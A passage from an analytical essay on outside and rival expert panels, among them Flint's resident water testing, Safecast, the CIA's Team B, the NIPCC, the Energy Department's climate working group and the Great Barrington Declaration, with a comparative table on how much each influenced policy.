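| 90th percentile | 11 ppb | 26.8 ppb |

Later records showed that lead service lines were about equally common in both samples, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because residents had tested worse homes. The study still can't rule out that worried people were more likely to volunteer.

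The city's procedure explains some of the gap. Flushing a tap the night before washes out lead that has built up, and the city's bottles had narrow necks, so people had to fill them slowly, which probably dislodges less lead. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that was a partner in the study, reported that Edwards's team tested 20 homes both ways and found significantly less lead with the city's method. Pieper and colleagues estimated that a sample meeting the federal rule, with half its homes on lead lines, would have given a result of about 32 ppb.

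The ACLU used freedom-of-information requests to find out how the city had chosen which homes to test. Officials had retested only 13 of the 100 homes from 2014, and all 13 had tested low the first time. On 25 June 2015, five days before the deadline, a state official told the city by email that its 39 results so far were over the limit and that he hoped the rest would be below it. Seven of the homes the city added in those last days were on one road where it had replaced the water main in 2007.

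### How two samples changed the result

To find a 90th percentile, sort the results from lowest to highest and go 90% of the way up the list. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) gives all 71 official results from 2015. Ninety per cent of 71 is 63.9, so the answer lies just short of the 64th result. The 63rd was 13 ppb and the 64th was 18 ppb:

13 + 0.9 × (18 − 13) = 17.5 ppb

That is over the limit of 15. The state then told the city to leave out two results, of 104 and 20 ppb. Ninety per cent of the remaining 69 is 62.1. The 62nd result was 11 ppb and the 63rd was 13 ppb:

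11 + 0.1 × (13 − 11) = 11.2 ppb

The city reported 11 ppb and passed. Published figures differ because statisticians have several ways of choosing a value between two results. SAS's software gives 18 ppb with the two samples and 13 without them, and Langkjær-Bain gives almost 19 and 12. By all of these methods, the city fails with the two samples and passes without them. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) calculated that leaving out only one would have given 15.5 ppb, still a fail. That figure is the average of 13 and 18. The method above gives 13, so leaving out one high result might have been enough for the city to pass.

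The state said the 104 ppb sample didn't qualify because Walters's home had a water filter, and the 20 ppb sample didn't qualify because it came from a business. These reasons would be more convincing if the state had checked the other samples as strictly. The city claimed that every home it tested had a lead service line, but only seven of the 69 did. Walters said the city had told her to disable the filter before the test, and a working filter should have lowered the reading anyway. The state denied altering the test to get a pass.

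Even an honest calculation would have been unreliable, because the city had no results between 13 and 18 ppb and a small change in the sample made the answer jump. SAS calculated that, without the two samples, the true 90th percentile could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 43 ppb. The official results therefore couldn't show whether Flint's water met the limit. The residents' sample was much larger, and that alone made it better evidence.

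### From denial to Detroit water

The state's spokesman answered the residents' results by blaming old houses with lead pipes. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, then checked whether lead was reaching children. Her team used her hospital's records to compare blood tests of children under five from January to mid-September 2013, before the switch, with tests from the same months of 2015. The share with elevated lead, meaning at least 5 micrograms per decilitre of blood, rose from 2.4% of 736 children to 4.9% of 737. In the areas where Virginia Tech had found the most lead in the water, it rose from 4.0% to 10.6%. Outside Flint, where the water hadn't changed, it did not rise significantly.

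The doubling amounts to only about 18 more children, but federal scientists later found a similar pattern. CDC's *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* covered 9,422 tests and found that the share with elevated results rose from 3.1% before the switch to 5.0% soon after it, then fell back once Flint returned to Detroit water. Researchers still disagree about how much lead the children absorbed. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* gives a preferred estimate of about half a microgram per decilitre on average, roughly the normal difference between children's winter and summer levels. Some of Flint's doctors think blood tests understate the exposure. Routine screening starts at age one, so it misses babies who drink formula made with tap water.

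Hanna-Attisha announced her first results on 24 September 2015, and the city issued a lead warning the next day. On 1 October the state's chief medical officer confirmed her findings, and the county told people not to drink the water. Flint returned to Detroit's supply on 16 October. Two days later the state's head of drinking water said his office had misread the federal rule. A task force appointed by the governor found that the governor's office had relied on wrong information from state agencies until early October, despite evidence from outside experts and months of complaints (Michigan Public, 2016).

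The residents' study was less decisive than its timing suggests. On 17 August, six days before Edwards told the city that sampling had begun, the state ordered Flint to set up corrosion control within six months. Del Toral and his colleagues had been pressing for it since the spring. Without the residents, Flint would probably still have had river water treated for corrosion by about February 2016. They may have brought the remedy forward by four months and helped Flint get a better one, because Detroit's water was both treated and less corrosive.

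Their claim to credit for the health warning is stronger. With an official figure of 11 ppb, the city had no duty to warn anyone. The water results alone didn't change officials' minds, but they prompted Hanna-Attisha's study and showed her which neighbourhoods to examine. In early September, more than two weeks before the city's warning, Virginia Tech also advised residents to filter or flush their water. This is a small case of substitution, because households could follow the outside scientists' advice while officials were still calling the water safe.

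### The federal lead rule after Flint

In 2018 the EPA's inspector general advised the agency to revise the lead rule. The agency was already working on a revision, and its critics had known about the rule's weaknesses since the Washington crisis of the early 2000s. The revision of October 2024 requires cities to remove virtually all lead service lines within about ten years. Flint made the case for the revision far better known, but the new rule came nine years after the residents' sampling and under a different president, so the sampling deserves only a small share of the credit.

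Water utilities challenged the revision, and a federal court heard the case on 30 September 2026. The Trump administration is defending the rule, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026), a press release from an environmental group that is also defending it. Cities have until 1 November 2027 to finish an inventory of their pipes and begin replacing them (National Association of Counties' *U.S. EPA releases guidance for compliance with lead pipe removal requirements* (2026)). Thousands of water systems still don't know where their lead pipes are (WPLG's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026)). Flint's records had the same gap when the city certified that it was testing the right homes.

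### Edwards and his critics in Flint

A student on the Virginia Tech team told Michigan Public (2016) that early in 2016 most residents were willing to work with the team because it had been the first to take them seriously and give them their own results. The city's new mayor then brought Edwards in to oversee water testing, and the EPA, which had criticised his first results, paid for the next three rounds of sampling.

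In September 2017 Edwards announced that Flint's lead levels were back to normal for a city with old lead pipes. Among the 145 homes that took part every summer, the 90th percentile lead level had fallen from 23.5 ppb in 2015 to 7.9 ppb. Michigan Public (2017) reported that he still advised residents to use filters.

Critics thought he was helping officials to close the matter. Truthdig's *Fraudulence in Flint*, a hostile article in a left-wing outlet, pointed to $168,307 in EPA grants and argued that suspect science had helped to get the crisis declared over. Critics also took the falling number of samples as a sign that residents no longer wanted the team in their homes. The team replied in Flint Water Study's *Correcting some misconceptions about our 9/15/2017 Press Conference* (2017) that it had dropped anyone who missed a round, to compare the same homes each time, and that the state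 had never funded its lead tests. Pieper and colleagues complained that they had been criticised by officials for finding lead and attacked by activists for finding less of it.

The team's defence of its method is sound, because dropping households that miss a round is a normal way to measure a trend. However, the people who stayed may have trusted the team more than those who left did. The grants deserved scrutiny, but the improvement matches the state's results for 2017, which were 6 and 7 ppb.

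The team's own data gave the critics a better argument. Pieper and colleagues estimated a 90th percentile lead level of 71.5 ppb in August 2017 among homes with lead service lines, based on only 22 homes. A family with a lead pipe could reasonably object to being told that the water was normal, even though the city as a whole met the federal limit. The researchers used the same sampling protocol in 2015 and 2017, so careful methods alone can't explain why people trusted the first result more than the last.

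### Safecast after Fukushima

Safecast's founders started it shortly after the Fukushima accident because they felt that people couldn't trust official information. Several thousand volunteers have carried radiation monitors and sent in readings for a public map that came to cover much of the world. *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* describes the project as very successful, though its map was offline in October 2024. The data and methods are open. Volunteers use a standard monitor, which makes their readings easier to check because a researcher who tests the monitor learns something about all of them.

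Other accounts support the complaint about information. *Low-Cost Sensor Deployment on a Public Minibus in Fukushima Prefecture* reports that residents of the prefecture found official communications neither reassuring nor informative enough. Local governments lent residents personal dosimeters, which record an individual's radiation dose. *External exposure assessment in the Fukushima accident area for governmental policy planning* notes that the results generally stayed private, although some municipalities published statistics.

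Safecast's map shows radiation levels at particular places, while the official dosimeters record the doses people receive, so a gap between them wouldn't prove either wrong. If the map shows 0.5 microsieverts an hour on a street corner, someone who stood there all year would receive about 4.4 millisieverts, while someone who spent two hours a day there would receive less than 0.4 from that spot. A fair comparison would use official readings from the same place and date as Safecast's. Agreement between the two would give people who distrusted the government a reason to believe its figures.

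Safecast is difficult to credit with a change in policy. Flint's residents tested their water against one legal limit and wanted officials to stop supplying it. Safecast published readings for people to use as they liked, so there is no specific demand to compare with later decisions on evacuation or clean-up. It clearly increased the information people could get without asking an official.

Outside measurements can also push a government to publish its own. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings online from an air pollution monitor on its roof. Langkjær-Bain writes that the Chinese government first called the data illegal, then quickly backed down and revised its air pollution policies. This wasn't citizen science, and Beijing had other reasons to clean its air, but the readings made the problem hard to deny.

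### What volunteers can miss

Flint's residents started measuring too late to catch the worst of the contamination. Virginia Tech researchers later estimated past lead levels from the city's sewage sludge and concluded, in Undark (2020), that more than three quarters of the above-normal exposure had come in June, July and August 2014. People had complained about the water since May 2014, but no outside group tested taps across the city until residents sampled them in August 2015, a year after that summer.

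They also had no samples from before the switch, so their results showed that Flint had a serious lead problem but not that the river had caused it. The evidence for the cause came from laboratory tests of the river water and Hanna-Attisha's comparison with 2013. The sludge estimates complicate that evidence because they put lead exposure after the summer of 2014 in the same range as before the switch, whereas she found more children with elevated lead in 2015 than in 2013. The sludge contains lead from the whole city and her records cover one hospital's patients, so both could be right if the lead had become concentrated in fewer homes.

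Lead is also unusually well suited to volunteer testing. Anyone can fill a bottle, a laboratory can measure the lead in it, and the law sets a threshold to compare the result with. Public panels on AI would mostly lack such a threshold. Even so, the residents needed a university's help. Edwards estimated that his team had spent close to $300,000 on Flint, much of it from a prize grant he received in 2007. Public donations later covered almost all of this, including one cheque for $70,000 and a few letters from Flint residents containing one-dollar bills.

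## Rival panels outside the scientific mainstream

Flint's residents challenged the official figures and were right. Other challengers have had influence despite being wrong about most of what they said, and one group copied the form of an official body without adopting its checks.

### Team B and Soviet nuclear forces

In 1976 the CIA convened Team B, a panel of outside experts, and gave it classified data to test the government's estimates of Soviet forces. Team B was therefore not a shadow body, and is included here as a contrast because few official advisers have opened their evidence to hostile experts.

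Each year the US intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, drafted mainly by the CIA. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff, shows that the forecasts of missile numbers were somewhat too high in 1961 and 1962. From 1963 to 1968 the longer-range forecasts were too low, often by hundreds of missiles. In 1975 a board of outside advisers to the president asked for independent experts to examine the agencies' data. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

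Two of the three outside teams dealt with the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". It had twelve weeks to do its work. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledged that the members had been "deliberately selected" for their sombre view of the Soviet threat.

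Team B's main complaint was that American analysts were "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide because they saw it that way themselves. Team B argued that Soviet military writings, bomb shelters and hardened command posts were signs that Soviet leaders thought they could fight a nuclear war and win.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate, 1964: long-range missile launchers by mid-1970 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |
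| Official estimate, 1965: the same by mid-1975 | 500 to 1,000 | 1,601 |
| Team B, 1976: Backfire bombers by early 1984 | perhaps 500 | 235 |
| Team B, 1976: mobile defences against missiles | deployed | none |

Team B, led by Pipes, had good reason to distrust the official missile forecasts, which had been much too low. But its own forecasts were biased in the opposite direction. Its bomber forecast was more than twice the real number, an error about as large as the official ones. It also expected the Soviet Union to press on with the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile that the Soviets never deployed.

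Team B's reasoning was sometimes worse than its numbers. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines without using sound. Given how much Moscow was spending on research, the members found this hard to understand and suggested that some such systems might already be in service. By that reasoning, Team B could infer a threat whether or not it found a system.

They also wrote that the civilian economy did not limit Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so soon. Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

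Soviet intentions are harder to settle. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews from the last days of the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders understood that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they still supported preparing to fight one. Team B correctly identified these preparations but wrongly inferred that the leaders expected to win.

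### Who defended Team B, and what it changed

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It supported outside review and praised the two technical teams, but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result on Soviet objectives. The CIA had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with generals and professors. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

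Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that people who already agreed with the estimates could hardly have tested them. Anyone checking the exaggerated "missile gap" of the early 1960s would likewise have picked sceptics. This is a good argument for choosing critics, but a panel made up only of critics can show how strong the opposing case is without showing which case is right. Pipes recalled that officials had told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed. Team B argued as an advocate, and the trouble began when press leaks presented its case as a finding.

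Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged only the procedure, when the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. Team B did badly by that test, though nobody could apply it fully in 1978.

Pipes claimed in *Team B* (1986) that the CIA's side had adopted his team's position by December 1976 and that later estimates were better for it. Howard Stoertz, who had run the official estimate, answered that the agencies had been growing more worried for years because evidence of a Soviet build-up kept mounting. He gave the outside teams some credit for later estimates paying more attention to Soviet military doctrine. Garthoff also found the direct effect small, and by 1980 the main text of the estimate again described "approximate nuclear parity".

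Team B mattered more outside the agencies. Its conclusions reached the front page of the New York Times in December 1976, just as a new lobby group, the Committee on the Present Danger, began to campaign for higher military spending. Some Team B members also belonged to the committee. According to Pipes, Ronald Reagan gave nearly 30 of the committee's members high posts in the first weeks of his presidency. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff.

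That is a large number of appointments, but the timing suggests Team B deserves little credit for Reagan's military build-up. Team B first met on 25 August 1976. By then Reagan had already attacked Ford's policy towards Moscow in that spring's primaries, and the lobby group's founders had agreed in March to form it. Team B probably gave an existing movement more authority, because its members had seen the secret evidence and most of their critics had not.

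### A second opinion on climate change

The Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC) began in 2003 under Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, as a self-described "Team B" for climate science, intended to rival the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Unlike the original Team B, it had no official standing. In September 2013, the month in which the IPCC released *Climate Change 2013: The Physical Science Basis*, the NIPCC published *Climate Change Reconsidered II: Physical Science*. WORLD's *A second opinion on global warming*, a sympathetic report, put the NIPCC volume at about 1,200 pages.

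The two panels' reports had similar covers, but the panels worked differently. Governments and scientific organisations nominate the IPCC's authors. Any qualified expert can comment on the drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The NIPCC's organisers chose its authors, who looked in the published literature for evidence that they thought the IPCC had neglected. Such a search can find real omissions, but authors who look only for what the other side missed will tend to conclude that the other side is wrong.

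The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, published the reports. *The Heartland Institute*, by the critical website DeSmog, cites a 2019 bankruptcy filing showing that Heartland had received $130,000 from Murray Energy, a coal company. The filing doesn't show that any of the money paid for the panel's reports, but readers still had reason to want to know about it before it came out in bankruptcy court.

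The panel's central claim, in a passage quoted by the reference publisher EBSCO, was that it had falsified the IPCC's conclusion that people had very likely caused most of the warming since 1979. It said carbon dioxide was "not responsible for current warming". If natural causes had been driving the warming, it should have slowed or reversed when those causes did. The sun's output has not risen since the 1980s, yet the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the warmest on record.

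The panel had a better point when it accused the IPCC of exaggerating future warming, because most climate models had simulated more warming from 1998 to 2012 than was measured. But the IPCC acknowledged this in its own 2013 report, so readers could learn of it without the rival panel.

No government adopted the NIPCC's conclusions as its official assessment. Heartland instead promoted them to teachers in a booklet called *Why Scientists Disagree about Global Warming*. According to Climate Feedback's *Report Heartland Institute sent to influence US teachers on climate change*, tens of thousands of science teachers had received unsolicited copies, and Heartland planned to reach every science teacher in public schools, more than 200,000 in all. The scientists Climate Feedback consulted gave the booklet an F. Nobody seems to have measured whether it changed what teachers taught.

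### The Energy Department's climate working group

In 2025 the US government set up its own dissenting climate panel. The immediate target was the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the basis for the agency's limits on greenhouse gases from cars. The Energy Department formed its Climate Working Group in March to give a "balanced" view, and the group sent a report to the EPA in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The public learned of the group only on 29 July, when the department released the report on the day the EPA proposed to repeal the finding, according to Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*.

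The five members had serious credentials. John Christy and Roy Spencer had built a widely used satellite temperature record, and Judith Curry had run a university department of earth sciences. Their position was milder than the NIPCC's. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the economic damage would be smaller than most experts believed.

More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the group of using evidence selectively and misreading studies. That month, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the same subject and concluded that the evidence of harm was now beyond scientific dispute. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already dissolved the working group.

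By then two advocacy groups had sued, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had also hosted the dismissed air pollution panel. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) objected that no member of the working group agreed with the scientific consensus. The suit relied on the 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and open. In December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken that law, and Judge William Young ordered it to hand over the working group's records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*).

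On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the law had applied to the group. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he considered the disclosure of records a sufficient remedy for the secrecy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. He did not rule on the science. The records included emails from members' private accounts (*Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*), and the Environmental Defense Fund put them online. The court could order this disclosure only because the government had convened the group, so the 1972 law gives nobody a right to the NIPCC's emails.

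Volcovici (2026) reported in *US federal court says Energy Dept climate group violated law* that the ruling might put the planned repeal at risk. The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026, basing the repeal legally on its reading of the Clean Air Act and not on the working group's science. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. The five scientists' report helped launch the proposal and then became a legal liability. The administration would probably have attempted the repeal without them, since it ended up not using their argument.

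### The Great Barrington Declaration

Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October 2020 in the Massachusetts town of that name, where the American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank, hosted them. Two of the three later held senior health posts.

The *Great Barrington Declaration* (Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya, 2020) proposed "focused protection". People at low risk would return to normal life at once, with schools, restaurants and sports open, and would build up immunity as they caught the virus. Society would protect those at high risk, for example by using staff who were already immune in nursing homes and delivering groceries to older people. It argued that the old were more than a thousand times more likely to die of COVID-19 than the young, and that lockdowns were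 causing harm, including missed cancer screenings and childhood vaccinations. The proposal was close to the opposite of Independent SAGE's "zero COVID".

The number of deaths depended heavily on how well high-risk people were protected. In a hypothetical country of 60 million people, 12 million are at high risk and 3% of them die if infected, compared with 0.05% of the other 48 million. If 60% of the low-risk group catch the virus, there are 28.8 million infections and about 14,400 deaths in that group. If protection limits infections to 5% of the high-risk group, another 18,000 people die. If 30% of the high-risk group are infected, 108,000 of them die.

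The critics' main objection was that the declaration gave no estimate of that percentage. The John Snow Memorandum, published by a rival group of scientists in the Lancet that month, argued that nobody could isolate such a large part of the population while the virus spread freely around it. Many older people live with younger relatives, and carers go home at night. The memorandum also expressed doubt that immunity after infection would last.

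The three scientists had access to senior officials that Independent SAGE never had in London. The day after signing, they met the US health secretary, Alex Azar, and Scott Atlas, an adviser to President Trump. The White House considered their approach, Axios reported, but never formally adopted it. In Britain, Gupta had joined a call with Boris Johnson on 20 September, two weeks before the declaration. Johnson then turned down SAGE's advice for a short lockdown. He was already reluctant, and he also heard from a scientist on the call who favoured lockdown, so it is hard to tell how much Gupta influenced him.

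Defenders of the Great Barrington Declaration emphasise its authors' credentials, which *Focused Protection* (Capitalism Magazine, 2023) says "nobody could fault." They also have a grievance about how officials responded. Four days after the signing, Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), called the authors "fringe" in an email to colleagues and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. A scientific agency should have been able to answer the argument about shielding without disparaging three professors.

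Much of the evidence supports the defenders on the harm done by lockdowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that lockdowns had saved lives, but also that they had disrupted childhood, delayed treatment for other illnesses and widened inequalities. The defenders were also right that risk differed steeply by age. Neither point shows that focused protection would have worked, because a policy can do harm and still be better than the alternative.

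Timing hurt the proposal most. In *COVID-19*, his case for the declaration, the Cambridge geographer Hulme doubted that vaccines would arrive soon enough to prevent the enormous harms of the existing policy. That was a reasonable doubt in October 2020, but Britain approved its first vaccine on 2 December and began vaccinating the oldest people first. Infections delayed until after vaccination were less likely to kill, so letting the virus spread that autumn would have lost much of that benefit.

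In 2025 Bhattacharya became director of the NIH, the post Collins had held, and Kulldorff chaired Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s new vaccine committee. The Great Barrington Declaration deserves more credit for these appointments than Team B does for its members' careers, because few people outside their fields had heard of either man before October 2020. Focused protection had no use by 2025, so they mainly brought into government their opposition to the experts who had rejected it.

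### Signs of a stronger body

Credentials don't distinguish these groups from stronger ones, because they all had real experts. Holding a minority position doesn't either, because Flint's residents and Miguel Del Toral were also in the minority. Four other signs are more useful, if readers also apply them to official bodies and popular critics.

Declared funding is the easiest to check. The declaration's host was known from the start, while Murray Energy's payments to Heartland became public through a bankruptcy. Independent SAGE was also slow to explain how large a role its activist backers played. Undeclared funding gives readers a reason to check who chose the question, though it doesn't make a claim false.

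Open data would have exposed Team B's errors sooner. The government kept its report secret until 1992, so for 16 years the public heard its conclusions without the forecasts that could discredit them. The official estimates were also secret. Openness alone isn't enough, though, because the NIPCC worked from published studies that anyone could read and still rejected mainstream climate science.

Review by opponents is harder to imitate. Team B met the CIA's analysts face to face on 5 November 1976, whereas the climate working group did not face its opponents before its report came out. Signatures are a poor substitute for such review. PolitiFact noted that the online signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration included a "Dr. Johnny Bananas". The John Snow Memorandum also collected thousands of signatures, which were no better as evidence about shielding.

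The last sign, which takes years to appear, is whether a group corrects its errors. In 2010 the IPCC publicly withdrew a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Heartland kept promoting its rejection of human-caused warming through the 2010s, according to EBSCO. Pipes was still defending Team B's main conclusion in 1986, two years after the target date of its bomber forecast, though secrecy rules stopped him from discussing the details. The CIA eventually published Garthoff's year-by-year list of the agency's failed missile forecasts next to the true figures.

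## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table scores every case on the same points. "Strong" evidence means the change would probably not have come when it did without the body. "Fair" means the body has a good claim to credit but others wanted the same change, and "weak" means something else explains the change better. Team B and the climate working group are included for contrast because the government convened both.

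| Case | What it asked for | What changed | Effect | Causal evidence | Own data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SAGE | Open advice, "zero COVID" | SAGE's names and minutes came out; some schools reopened later | Disclosure effect, substitution | Weak | No |
| Labour in opposition, 2022 | A windfall tax | Ministers taxed oil and gas profits | Adoption | Fair | No |
| Shadow chancellors Brown and Osborne | An independent central bank; a budget watchdog | Both created them within weeks of taking office | Entry into office | Strong | No |
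| Canada's alternative budget | More social spending, realistic forecasts | Parliament later created a budget officer | None clear | Weak | Own forecasts |
| Philippine budget initiative | Named sums for four fields | Congress added billions of pesos | Adoption | Fair | No |
| IFS, September 2022 | A forecast for the tax cuts | A new chancellor dropped most of the cuts | Brief substitution | Weak | Own forecasts |
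| US shadow banking committee | Early action at fixed capital levels | A 1991 law did a weaker version | Adoption | Fair | No |
| Shadow interest-rate committees | A particular rate | Nothing traceable | None | None | Some forecasts |
| Dismissed air pollution panel | An annual limit of 8 to 10 | The next government chose 9 | Entry into office, late adoption | Weak | No |
| US paediatricians and Vaccine Integrity Project | Keeping the earlier vaccine advice | 29 states and Washington, DC left some federal advice | Substitution | Weak for states, fair for the lawsuit | No |
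| Flint residents | Safe water | A health warning and a return to Detroit's water | Adoption, some substitution | Strong | Yes |
| Safecast | Nothing specific | Volunteers mapped radiation | None clear | None | Yes |
| Team B (convened by the CIA) | Bleaker Soviet estimates | Members joined Reagan's government | Entry into office | Weak | Secret official data |
| NIPCC | Rejection of the IPCC's findings | Nothing official | None | None | No |
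| Climate working group (convened by the Energy Department) | Doubt about climate harm | The EPA repealed its finding on other grounds | None clear | Weak | No |
| Great Barrington Declaration | "Focused protection" | Two authors took senior health posts | Entry into office | Fair | No |

### Who acted on the advice

The table has 14 cases besides the two government-convened panels. In four, the government of the day took up the proposal. In six, any influence came through other decision-makers or a later change of government, and in four nothing clear changed. Indirect influence was therefore more common than direct adoption, but the evidence for it is mostly rated weak, while the evidence for all four adoptions is rated fair or strong.

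Even when a shadow body's proposals were adopted, the body had rarely convinced the officials it was shadowing. Congress passed the 1991 law over the opposition of bank regulators. In the Philippines, legislators added money to the president's proposed budget. Only Rishi Sunak and the officials responsible for Flint's water reversed themselves, and by then Sunak faced record oil profits and the Flint officials faced the results of children's blood tests.

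A shadow body can replace an official adviser only if somebody has the legal power to act on its advice. American states can write their own vaccine schedules and English head teachers could delay reopening, but no bank can borrow from the Bank of England at the rate a shadow committee prefers. This helps explain why the shadow interest-rate committees have achieved so little in decades of careful work. People who stop following the official adviser may also ignore its rivals. Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that some paediatricians who no longer felt able to send families to the CDC were writing their own guidance.

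Taking office helped Gordon Brown and George Osborne most, who arrived with a plan and the power to carry it out. The experts who took posts in 2021 and 2025 owed their positions to presidents who already wanted a change of direction.

### Which demands succeeded

Officials agreed most readily to requests to publish information. The government gave up little by naming SAGE's members, which is also why Independent SAGE deserves little credit for the disclosure. The cases offer less evidence about requests to measure something, because Flint's residents and Safecast's volunteers did the measuring themselves.

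No government adopted a whole strategy from a body that stayed outside it. Zero COVID, focused protection and the Canadian alternative budget came from different political directions, and all failed. To adopt a whole strategy, officials have to change their view of the problem as well as their answer to it. Cairney found that in the weeks before the first lockdown, UK ministers and SAGE's advisers had agreed that the problem was how to manage the virus over a long period without overwhelming hospitals. They had already rejected the elimination strategy that some outside scientists proposed before Independent SAGE formed and took it up.

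Among the demands that required some sacrifice from governments, the most successful were single measures that fitted into existing arrangements, such as a tax, a sum for school building or a graduated set of capital levels. Independence for the Bank of England was a much larger change, but a chancellor introduced it himself.

Defending an existing policy is easier than winning a new one, at least for lobbyists. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes a study in which American interest groups succeeded in 74% of their attempts to block a change, but in just over half of their attempts to get one. Blocking looks easier partly because many proposals fail regardless of who opposes them. Still, the paediatricians' academy had this advantage, because it asked states to keep their existing recommendations, while most other bodies in the table wanted something new.

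Having their own data was decisive only for Flint's residents, who could replace the wrong number that officials were relying on. Safecast had far more data but wasn't using it to demand anything. The shadow banking committee collected no data and didn't need any, because nobody disputed that banks were failing, only what regulators should have to do about it.

### Credibility choices and their costs

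A group that borrows the official adviser's name gets attention at once but also confuses people about its role. Three years after Independent SAGE was formed, one of its members was still explaining, in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), that it had not been set up to challenge SAGE's advice, although its name suggested otherwise. The word "shadow", which the economists' committees use, is more honest because it shows both which body the group copies and that the group isn't official. The Vaccine Integrity Project did without an official-sounding name and gained standing by working with the American Medical Association.

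Groups also have to decide whether to show their disagreements. Independent SAGE refused Allyson Pollock's dissent notes in order to protect its influence. The Bank of England's shadow committee publishes every member's vote, and the air pollution panel published individual comments alongside its joint letter. Neither seems to have lost standing as a result. But the shadow banking committee, which argued in private and issued joint statements, has a better claim to have changed the law than any of the other three, so presenting a united view may well help a group to be heard.

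The argument for publishing dissent is that it helps readers judge how much weight to give a committee's agreement. Neuenkirch and Siklos found that shadow committees reached consensus far more easily when there was no pressure to change interest rates, which is when the decision was easiest. *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design* (Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues, 2018) combined six reviews covering 444 studies of expert groups. One review found that committees monitoring clinical trials made more mistakes when members voiced a limited range of opinions or had a biased leader. Groups drawn from a single specialty tended towards extreme choices. Behdinan and colleagues recommended six to twelve members with varied expertise and initial views.

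That evidence is of low to moderate quality and comes mostly from medicine, but it is relevant to these cases. Independent SAGE was close to the recommended size and had a good mix of disciplines, yet one of its chairs called its members "generally similar-minded". Team B's members also had varied backgrounds, but its organisers chose them because they agreed.

Money from campaigners does less damage to a group's credibility if the group declares it early. The Vaccine Integrity Project named its donor at the start. The air pollution panel was hosted by an organisation that was openly fighting the administration, so critics could discount its advice accordingly. Independent SAGE's backers raised only about £40,000, far less than the vaccine project's first gift, but did more damage to the group's credibility because they described their full role a year late. No source of money is neutral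 to everyone. Marc Edwards lost some of Flint's trust after taking government grants, which most people would consider cleaner than donations from campaigners.

Finally, a group can recommend policy or only assess the evidence. The Vaccine Integrity Project only assesses the evidence, which makes it harder to call its reviewers partisan but leaves them dependent on others to turn their findings into recommendations. Independent SAGE did both, which made it easier to attack as partisan. The Daily Mail called it a "left wing cabal" the day after it formed, according to *Normal Island*, a study of nationalism in British debate about COVID-19. Labour's shadow health secretary, Jonathan Ashworth, sometimes appeared at its briefings, which made it look more partisan.

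Members of Independent SAGE later wondered whether they would have achieved more by building alliances with opposition parties or trade unions. They had avoided this for fear of looking political, but the group got a reputation for partisanship anyway. The people behind the Philippine initiative had no such fear, and its proposals won funding.

### Being right and being on the winning side

The cases don't fit well with the idea that people remember these bodies because events proved them right, rather than for their influence. Canada's alternative forecasters and the European Central Bank's shadow committee were both right for a time without any visible influence. Team B got its bomber forecast badly wrong, but some of its members still went into government.

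Being on the side that later won explains much more. Everyone in the table who took office did so after a change of government. One president refused to change the air pollution limit, and it was lowered under a later one. Party also explains most of why some states kept the federal vaccine schedule and others left it.

This explanation does not account for four cases, the 1991 banking law, the windfall tax, the Philippine additions and Flint, because the same party or leader was in power before and after the change. In all four, someone had worked out a specific remedy for a problem that voters or legislators could see. At least three also had help from inside government: a Senate aide for the banking rule, an EPA scientist in Flint, and friendly legislators in Manila. But a visible problem and a willing insider could produce a change without a shadow body, so the conditions that help such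 a body influence policy also make its influence harder to prove.

### What research adds, and the bias in this selection

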